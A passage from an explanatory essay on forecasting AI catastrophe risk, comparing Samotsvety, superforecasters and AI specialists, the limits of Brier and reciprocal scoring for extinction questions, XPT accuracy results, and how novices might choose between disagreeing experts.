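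They are well known as strong Metaculus forecasters, but that reputation doesn't establish how they rank, so their standing needs the same checking as Samotsvety's. Their risk estimates also need separate evidence, because a long timeline doesn't imply a low risk by 2100, and founding a company to automate work doesn't prove that its founders think AI is safe. Besiroglu's calculation of a 2.6% risk of near-extinction from AI is not his own estimate, since he was combining Metaculus forecasts.

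Sempere is a better-documented exception. He ranked just behind Lifland and has spent years working on global catastrophes alongside worried colleagues, yet he put the chance of AI doom at about 10%, lower than Lifland's estimate.

### Study, belief or colleagues

Three things could explain why some forecasters who work on AI are worried about catastrophe. Studying AI may have raised their estimates of the risk, they may have chosen the work because they were already worried, or their views may have shifted towards those of their colleagues and employers.

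Lifland's move to full-time AI forecasting fits the second explanation best. He gave his 35% estimate more than a year before he began drafting *AI 2027*. He had also called Kokotajlo's review of Carlsmith's report one of the two most convincing, so the two agreed on much of the subject before they worked on the scenario together.

The same question still applies to the period before 2022. Lifland called Carlsmith's report the biggest input to his estimate, which supports the first explanation. He also wrote that Samotsvety's discussions had moved him somewhat, which could support the first or the third. A group can change someone's mind with good arguments or just by being worried, and the person may not be able to tell which happened. Lifland had also done AI research as a student, so he wasn't an outsider whose opinion others could have recorded before he took up the subject.

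Lifland's AGI dates are better documented than his risk estimate, and they don't look like simple conformity. Most of the change from 2050 to 2031 happened before work on *AI 2027* began. Superforecasters with no connection to the project also came to expect AGI much sooner, so the news about AI is enough to explain a large shift. When both men moved their dates later after publication, the gap between them widened from three years to five. But agreement on dates is separate from agreement on danger, and there is no similar record for Lifland's risk estimate.

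Incentives are harder to rule out because they differ from person to person. Warnings about takeover bring attention to a non-profit that studies it, while a company selling automation has reason to prefer customers and investors who aren't afraid of it. Lifland's and Erdil's public positions both suit their employers. This could be because their jobs shaped their beliefs or because they took jobs that matched what they already believed.

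Old forecasts could distinguish between these explanations. Metaculus has asked about AI catastrophe since 2018 and stores the date of each user's predictions. If forecasters who later moved into AI released their histories on those questions, readers could see whether their estimates were already high, rose while they were studying, or rose only after they joined a new organisation. The histories of equally accurate users who never moved into AI would show how much forecasters' estimates changed in general over the same years.

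People who leave AI work would also be informative. If a former employee's estimate drops within a year of leaving, without any important news about AI, colleagues or incentives probably influenced the earlier estimate. If it stays the same, the person either learned something lasting on the job or believed it from the start, and only a forecast from before the job could show which.

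## Why forecasting scores say little about extinction questions

On most questions, people can judge forecasters by waiting for the outcome and comparing scores. This would reveal very little about extinction forecasts. Nobody would be left to calculate scores after an extinction, and survival would do little to separate worried forecasters from the rest, because even most of the worried ones think it more likely.

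### Half of the score is missing

The Brier score normally rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports r can expect a penalty of:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The first part applies if the event happens and the second if it doesn't, and the total is smallest when r equals p.

If the event is human extinction, nobody is left to impose the first part of the penalty. What remains is:

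(1 − p)r²

The expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability, r, is 0, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who believes the probability of extinction is 25% can expect a penalty of 0.047 for reporting that figure and none for reporting zero. Someone who believes it is 0.38% would lower their expected penalty by only 0.000014 by reporting zero, so the more worried forecaster has much more to gain from hiding their view.

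Lesser disasters create a weaker version of the problem. If s is the chance that somebody still keeps score after the disaster, the best report is:

r = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

Someone who gives AI takeover a 25% chance, and thinks a forecasting site would have an even chance of surviving one, would expect to score best by reporting 14%, because the forecast is scored only if the site survives. But an AI catastrophe could leave nearly 90% of people alive, so the site's chance of surviving might be close to 100% and the distortion small.

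The jokes on jzima's extinction question at Metaculus rely on this logic, though the writer of one called it only "pseudo humorous". Another user estimated the value of the points for a low forecast. The user guessed that Metaculus had a 6% chance of existing in 2100, that a current user had a 1% chance of being alive then, and that a surviving user had perhaps a 15% chance of still caring. The chance of all three is roughly one in 10,000.

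A reward this distant is unlikely to make many people lie, and just as unlikely to make them work hard on an honest answer. Lying for points would be more tempting on a question about extinction by 2030, because users would still want the points when they arrived. It can't explain the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters, because neither group expected anyone to score its forecasts for 2100 against the outcome.

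### What survival to 2100 would show

Imagine that one person gives extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance and another gives it 25%. (Samotsvety's 25% was for takeover, but the arithmetic is the same for any event.) If humanity survives, the first person will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the second 75%. The evidence favours the first by:

0.9962 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33 to 1

A reader who began by trusting the two forecasters equally should end up trusting them 57% to 43%. Their Brier scores, 0.000014 and 0.0625, would look far more decisive because they differ by a factor of more than 4,000. But the Brier score on a single question only measures how far the forecast was from the outcome, and an outcome that both forecasters thought likely is weak evidence of which of them was right.

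Extinction would favour the second person's forecast by 66 to 1, but nobody would be alive to score it. Anyone able to check the scores will therefore find that the lowest forecasts did best, whether the danger was small or humanity was lucky.

The years since 2022 provide even less evidence. If the 25% risk were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, four years of survival would favour the low forecast by about 1.015 to 1. Many worried forecasters also expect the danger to come from AI more capable than today's, so they would have predicted no catastrophe in the early years.

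### How many questions a fair test would need

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, so forecasters usually pool many questions. If someone correctly gives each of n independent events a probability q, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − q)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject a claim when the chance of such a result falls below 5%.

| Claimed probability of each event | Questions needed to reject it, if no event happens |
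|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 12% | 24 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 2.13% | 140 |
| 0.38% | 787 |

Events would count against low forecasts much faster, since a single event among the first 13 questions would be enough to reject a forecast of 0.38% by the same convention.

Most of these numbers are manageable, since a typical season of the Good Judgment Project had more than 100 questions. But comparable questions are hard to find, because they would have to concern something like a civilization building machines more capable than itself, and people know of only one civilization that might. Dividing the century into 78 yearly questions doesn't help, because the answers would depend on the same unknown facts. If advanced AI is easy to control, it will probably be easy to control in most years, and years before such AI exists hardly test the claim.

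Broader comparisons exist, but they are loose. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The choice of comparison can also affect the answer, as it did in the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned participants.

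Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a long record on other subjects wouldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each forecaster answers a separate set of questions. Under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. Under the Brier score, each would have to answer about a trillion.

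Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so ordinary luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on the 99% of events above the 1% floor, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A determined organiser could collect that many questions about bank failures or plane crashes. The results would help show how well both worried and unworried forecasters handle small probabilities. They would not show whether those forecasters understand AI.

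### Forecasts five to twenty-five years ahead

A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 has a time horizon more than 130 times as long as that of the average question in Karvetski's study of superforecasters. There is very little evidence about accuracy at the horizons in between. Rethink Priorities, a research group, examined 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website for hobbyists, and only 1,369 of them had horizons longer than five years. Open Philanthropy found that many older long-range predictions are too vague to check. The XPT will eventually help, but the Forecasting Research Institute has so far scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-term.

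In the longest useful test, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists about events 5, 10 and 25 years away. Thirteen people took part in the first round, in 1988, and 34 in the second, in 1997. They judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in the second round, which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 and published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

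Some skill lasted over time in forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons, where specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists. The specialists also beat a formula that was given the actual frequency of such changes in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092). Errors grew on both subjects as the forecast period lengthened, but about two and a half times as fast on borders.

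If errors kept growing at those rates, then after about 44 years for borders and 110 years for nuclear weapons, non-specialists' forecasts would be no better than always answering 50%. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 looks 78 years ahead, which is between the two. Extending a straight line so far past the data is speculative, but it suggests that the accuracy of such a forecast depends heavily on whether AI is closer in difficulty to nuclear weapons or to borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the period was calm, whereas AI development has been fast and turbulent.

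Their 1997 question about whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat is the closest to a question about extinction.

| | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for the next 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| Average forecast for the next 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Brier score, given that no war came | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Brier score if war had come in 1997–2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Brier score if war had come in 2007–2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

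The specialists scored better because no war came, and would have scored worse if one had. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that whenever a sudden disaster happens, the best forecasters will look bad if they had thought it less likely than other people did. When no disaster happens, the people who worried least look best. The two groups also gave nearly the same forecasts for 100 years ahead (40% and 42%), so knowing which group was more skilled wouldn't have changed a reader's view of the coming century.

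Larger collections of forecasts give mixed evidence on how accuracy changes as people forecast further ahead. On PredictionBook, Rethink Priorities found that the average Brier score improved from 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead to 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, probably because people ask easier questions about the distant future. On Metaculus, it worsened slightly, from 0.151 to 0.169 at the longest range. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav compared forecasts on the same question and found that those made further ahead were less accurate on both sites.

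Both sites' users also overestimated how often things would happen, and the error grew the further ahead they forecast, which is some evidence against high forecasts. A rough correction that Rethink Priorities fitted to PredictionBook forecasts of more than five years would turn 25% into about 11%. But it would also turn 0.38% into a negative number, and Rethink Priorities warns against using it as a formula to adjust other forecasts. Tetlock's participants made errors in both directions, overestimating the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimating changes to borders.

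### Scoring forecasters against one another

For questions about distant dates, the XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with two separate teams, in which each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If each team expects the other to look hard for the truth, looking for the truth is also the best way to match the other team's median.

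Other results are also stable. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all lazily say zero, say 100 million after a quick search, or say 500 million after serious work. In each case, anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. The lazy results disappear if the others know that one of the three always works hard and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

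On AI risk, that second condition is doubtful, because good forecasters have studied the same report and reached very different estimates. The mathematical model behind the method also assumes that each person's research gives an unbiased estimate of the truth, so that individual errors cancel out. If everyone's research is instead wrong by the same amount, b, the forecasts cluster around the truth plus b. The forecasters still match one another just as closely, so b doesn't affect their scores. Two teams could both earn perfect scores for predicting their own colleagues even if everyone on one team says 25% and everyone on the other says 0.38%.

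Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 members of the public, who answered ten questions about outcomes less than four weeks away, such as oil prices, the weather and Covid cases. People scored on how well they matched a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who weren't rewarded for accuracy. On a second measure, which also counted how uncertain people said they were, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on real outcomes. The experiment shows the method can make people try harder on short-term questions where careful research helps.

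A second study dealt more directly with unanswerable questions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many lives 13 policies would save from Covid in the United States. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of total deaths were far too low. The combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and 110,212 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. The 2020 total was within the range the forecasters considered plausible, but the teams' agreement about policies did not keep them from sharing a large error.

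In the XPT, people with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. Hadshar reports that the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of AI specialists, only five people, gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the specialists. This would be a good reason to lower one's own estimate if reciprocal scores reflected accuracy on distant questions. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their higher scores may reflect how well they know one another rather than how well they can predict AI.

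### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these numbers. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, and the second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Estimates of asteroid risk combine the two, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to calculate how often large ones occur. For AI extinction, there are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from.

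The third way to justify a forecast is to point to the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at one task doesn't establish skill at a completely different one. In their example, someone who has predicted elections very well announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, and few people would believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government has to be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom, and that a forecaster's good record isn't an explanation.

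The alien example is a little unfair to AI forecasters, many of whom give evidence and arguments. It is fairer to bare figures such as Samotsvety's takeover forecast, which the group published without its members' reasons. The XPT published extensive reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor praise them as transparent but regard them as mostly the same sort of speculation that anyone might engage in.

They give several reasons why estimates might be too high, including the overlap between forecasting and effective altruism. They also argue that scoring encourages higher forecasts, since under the logarithmic score a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. This holds for zero but not for low forecasts in general. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecast of 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low, has an expected penalty only 0.036 above the lowest possible, while a forecast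 of 10%, which is ten times too high, has one 0.071 above it.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low. In their view, people who want to restrict AI development carry the burden of proof, so only the high estimates need defending. That principle concerns who should have to justify a policy and gives no reason to think low estimates are more accurate. If their case about reliability is right, it weakens a 0.38% estimate as reassurance as much as it weakens a 25% estimate as a warning. A reader replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions and is hard to reconcile with the essay's confident claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

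The main reply to them is that governments can't avoid acting on some estimate, even an unstated one. Take an invented safety measure that would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, at a cost that a government considers as bad as a million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the measure is worthwhile if:

0.1 × p × 8 billion > 1 million

This is true whenever p is above 0.0125% × 10, or 0.125%. A government that rejects the measure on these terms is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it never states a probability. Both 0.38% and 25% are above this threshold, so the government wouldn't need to decide between them. If the measure's downsides were as bad as 100 million deaths, the threshold would be 12.5%, and the decision would depend on which forecaster the government believed.

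Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. The same reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work well if the danger is high. Forecasts of nearer events could help in choosing policies. In a 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues argue that even modest improvements in forecasting one to five years ahead could save a great many lives.

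Another reader pointed out that these figures are hard to use for choosing a policy, because they can depend on how forecasters expect people to respond to the danger. An asteroid is less likely to destroy humanity if people would try to deflect it, but that lower risk is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. With AI, the danger is harder to separate from the response, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a product that people will buy. Some XPT teams gave future regulation as a reason for low risk, so part of the superforecasters' 0.38% may depend on precautions that governments haven't yet taken. A high forecast could also lead to precautions that prevent the disaster, and would then look like a false alarm.

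## Whether more accurate forecasters give lower AI risk estimates

According to the statistical version of the argument from skill, forecasters with better scores tend to think extinction less likely. Researchers can test this using forecasters' scores, though the scores can't show who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute published such a test in September 2025, when 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers.

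### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of each long-run risk. The medians showed no consistent pattern from the least accurate group to the most accurate. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

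A weak relationship could still exist. If the institute scored about 160 people, chance alone could easily produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a true correlation of that size might go unnoticed. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes the observed correlation smaller. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. But a strong tendency for better forecasters to give lower estimates should have shown up.

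The participants were also similar in skill. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The XPT therefore provides little evidence on whether skilled forecasters worry less than unskilled ones. But this narrow range of skill is the relevant one for the dispute over AI risk, because superforecasters, Samotsvety and many of the experts are all far better forecasters than the public.

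The choice of questions should, if anything, have helped people who expect little to happen. Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. People with low risk estimates presumably tend to expect no upheaval, yet they weren't noticeably more accurate.

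XPT participants with better reciprocal scores did give lower estimates, but those scores measured skill at predicting other participants, not events.

### Four questions about AI progress

The superforecasters and experts tied in accuracy overall, but not on AI. The table below shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. Three were about scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

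| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The AI specialists also gave a higher median probability of extinction caused by AI (3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters). A reader of this table alone might conclude that people who understand AI better are more worried about it.

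Four such closely related questions can't support that conclusion. Language models improved faster than almost everyone expected, which largely settled all four, so anyone who foresaw this would have done well on the whole set. Counted as a single question, the results favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the questions were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1. The results also concern the speed of AI progress rather than its danger.

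The climate questions give another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among climate experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or they may have shared a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI.

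The institute's summary does not include a separate correlation between individuals' accuracy on the AI questions and their AI risk estimates. Such a correlation would be hard to interpret because, with only four questions, it would mostly show whether people who expected fast progress also expected more danger.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's experiment tracking forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 produced a similar ranking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while forecasters from another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress by the widest margins. The review calls the Hypermind group superforecasters, which doesn't necessarily mean that Good Judgment had certified them. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the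 Hypermind group's were still too low. These findings are only partly independent of the XPT result, since both studies included the MATH benchmark and covered the same surge in language models.

### A worried crowd's forecasts for 2025

The XPT's participants mostly gave low estimates of AI risk. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began a survey about the coming year, and its respondents were much more worried. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

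The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Almost three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. That wording covers more than extinction caused by AI, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the XPT's medians.

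| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
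| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were good, except for Cybench. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on the benchmark jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

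The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. The survey's starting value was partly out of date, but even tripling the correct value of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, so the group was overconfident as well as too low. It also expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. Public concern is one of the things that might restrain AI companies, so overestimating it doesn't show that the respondents exaggerate danger, and neither does underestimating revenue.

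The survey's other questions were more closely related to catastrophe. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The largest error was on the weapons question, where this group, although worried about AI, underestimated how much it could help non-experts with such weapons.

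Epoch AI also compared respondents by when they expected high-level machine intelligence. On the five benchmarks, those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and the rest averaged +0.059 (higher was better). Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one between their averages would arise by chance 39% of the time. Those who expected it by 2030 therefore did no better than the others. But Epoch AI didn't compare respondents' accuracy with their estimates of the danger.

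Some individuals did very well. Peter Wildeford, whose AI risk estimate is higher than the average superforecaster's, came 14th. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third, despite overestimating nearly every benchmark score and predicting only about $17 billion in revenue. Cotra later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she saw a 0.5% chance of AI systems escaping human control beyond recovery by the end of 2026. Forecasters who worry about the coming decades may therefore give low probabilities for the coming year, so their long-term fears need not lower their scores on near-term questions.

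The survey shows that a group with high estimates of AI risk can make respectable short-term forecasts about AI, but it can't show that worried people forecast better than sceptics. The respondents chose to take part, and no comparable group of sceptics answered the same questions.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus users have also been more worried about AI than the median superforecaster. Their good general record is part of the case for listening to them, but their record on AI is weaker. Metaculus (2023) analysed 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI and found that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The community's score across all of the site's questions was about 0.126.

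The AI questions may have been harder. On events whose true probability is about 29% or 71%, even a forecaster who knows the true probability can expect a Brier score of about 0.207. Metaculus simulated outcomes for the 64 questions on the assumption that the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The result is therefore compatible with good calibration, but it gives much less evidence of skill than the site's overall score does.

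A separate tournament offered prize money for AI forecasts, which might have encouraged more careful work. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The weighted Metaculus prediction had an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions with numerical answers. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

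Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, so whether they appear to underestimate or overestimate AI progress depends on which category is used to judge them.

In an earlier and smaller contest, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had an average log score of 1.766 on 11 numerical questions. That is much better than 0.701, but the questions were different, so the gap may be due more to their difficulty than to the participants' skill.

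Forecasts can be well calibrated overall but biased in important areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but "some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias".

None of these analyses compares users' accuracy with their own estimates of AI risk. The nearest substitute is to compare the community prediction with the weighted prediction, which implied a lower risk of AI disaster. The weighted prediction's error was 12% lower than the community's on the 64 yes/no AI questions but 7% higher on 88 AI questions with numerical answers, so this comparison doesn't clearly support the lower risk estimates.

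### What the missing correlation means for the argument

In the earlier invented example, 80 of 100 more accurate forecasters put AI risk below 1%, and only 50 of 100 less accurate ones do. Someone picked at random from all 200 has a 65% chance of holding the low view. Learning that this person is in the more accurate group raises the chance to 80%, so accuracy and low estimates are correlated. If 65 people in each group held the low view, the correlation would be zero, and learning the person's accuracy would leave the chance at 65%.

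The XPT data look much more like the second case. Most XPT participants may still give low estimates of AI risk, but the better forecasters among them don't do so noticeably more often. Forecasting skill is therefore not a reason to favor low estimates, at least among people as capable as these participants.

The zero correlation doesn't support high estimates either, because the most accurate participants weren't consistently more worried than the others. Anyone who cites Samotsvety's victories as evidence for 25% would also have to show that short-range accuracy carries over to AI risk, which hasn't been shown. But the zero correlation doesn't mean 0.38% and 25% are equally plausible, since there can be good reasons unrelated to forecasting scores to prefer one of them.

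Forecasting skill could matter even if accuracy and risk estimates are uncorrelated. If the typical participant's estimate was already about right, the better forecasters would have no reason to give higher or lower estimates than the rest, but their estimates should lie closer together. The median of the pooled XPT forecasts for AI extinction was about 1%, so close agreement around that figure among the most accurate participants would be some evidence for it. Checking for such agreement would require the spread of estimates within each of the four accuracy groups, which their medians don't show.

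The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute can compare risk estimates with accuracy over about eight years instead of three. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one.

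## How to choose between skilled groups that disagree

Someone who can't judge the arguments about AI risk has to decide whose estimate to adopt. They could trust the forecasters with the best general record, those with the best record on AI, or the people who have studied the question most. They could also combine everyone's estimates.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examines how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence that can help: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, third parties' opinions of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

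### Trusting the best record

Goldman thinks track records may be the most useful of his five sources of evidence, because novices can often check a prediction they could never have made. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an expert could work out whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it does. Nobody would be left to see a prediction of human extinction come true, so a forecaster's record has to come from other questions, and the novice has to decide which ones are similar enough to count.

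General forecasting records don't settle the dispute over AI. Samotsvety and the superforecasters have comparable records, and among the XPT's participants accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of AI risk. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, adds that success at short-range forecasting can teach habits that fail over longer periods. He imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. Until the first one strikes, people who say roughly 0% every year will have a better record than people who say 2%. The chance of no catastrophe in the first 30 years is 55%, so a forecaster who gives exactly the right probability could easily have the worse record for a whole career.

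The best argument for generalists is that an AI catastrophe would depend on politics, regulation and business as well as technology. Nobody has a proven record in all of these, so skill at weighing unfamiliar evidence may matter most. One forum commenter places forecasting questions on a spectrum from geopolitics, where generalists do well, to choosing a chess move, where any strong player would beat them, but couldn't say where long-range questions about AI belong.

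Judging people by their record on AI counts against the superforecasters, who underestimated progress on benchmarks more than the specialists did. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a newer example. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous math problems with million-dollar prizes) by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A single surprise proves little, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but errors in the same direction year after year are harder to attribute to chance.

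However, people who foresaw fast progress disagree about the danger. Samotsvety's record on AI is also limited. The XPT's AI specialists have a better documented record on capabilities, and they gave a 12% chance of AI catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. Someone who follows this rule strictly would therefore end up between the two famous figures.

### Trusting the people who have studied it most

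When Lifland published the team's AI forecasts in 2022, he included a personal ranking of whose estimates of AI risk deserve weight, which appears on Samotsvety's website:

1. Individuals who seem to have great judgement and have spent a very long time forecasting AI risk, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith.
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts.
3. A combined forecast from superforecasters.
4. Individual AI specialists who seem to have great judgement but haven't spent long on forecasting the risk.

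He was least sure where to rank the AI specialists, who he thought could belong anywhere from second to fourth. He gave little weight to everything else, including surveys of AI researchers. He thought most researchers don't consider it their job to think about what very powerful AI will do, and that many lack great judgement. One of his teammates was more open to these surveys and said researchers' views informed his own.

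Lifland admitted that he was biased in placing his own team above the superforecasters. Goldman uses a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how much an interest can matter. In that study, 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Lifland had less at stake than a drug company and disclosed his interest, but the same ranking from an outsider would be better evidence.

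Lifland's ranking gives only limited support to high estimates. Carlsmith, whom Lifland puts in the top group, gave a little over 10% for catastrophe by 2070, and lowered his estimate somewhat after superforecasters reviewed his report. Someone who deferred to him would be closer to 10% than to Samotsvety's 25%, although Samotsvety's estimate covers thirty more years.

Novices also struggle to tell who has "great judgement". Goldman suggests watching a debate to see which expert can answer the other's points, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are correct. He warns that quick, smooth replies may only reflect practice at debating. This test has a further problem on AI risk, because people worried about it have spent far more time preparing answers than sceptics have.

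### The case for the reverse order

A reader could reasonably turn Lifland's ranking upside down and put a combined forecast from superforecasters first, Samotsvety second and individual specialists last.

Individual estimates such as Carlsmith's can shift with the forecaster's mood, and averaging many people's forecasts removes some of that noise. Good Judgment also chose its superforecasters for their accuracy, without regard to their opinions about AI, whereas people who spend years on AI risk are likely to have started out worried, and few of them have had their forecasts scored. Sempere quotes a review by the programmer Dan Luu, which found that futurists who applied a few big ideas to every subject usually predicted badly. The accurate ones knew their subjects deeply, but they also tended to learn from past mistakes, and specialists in AI catastrophe have had little chance to do that.

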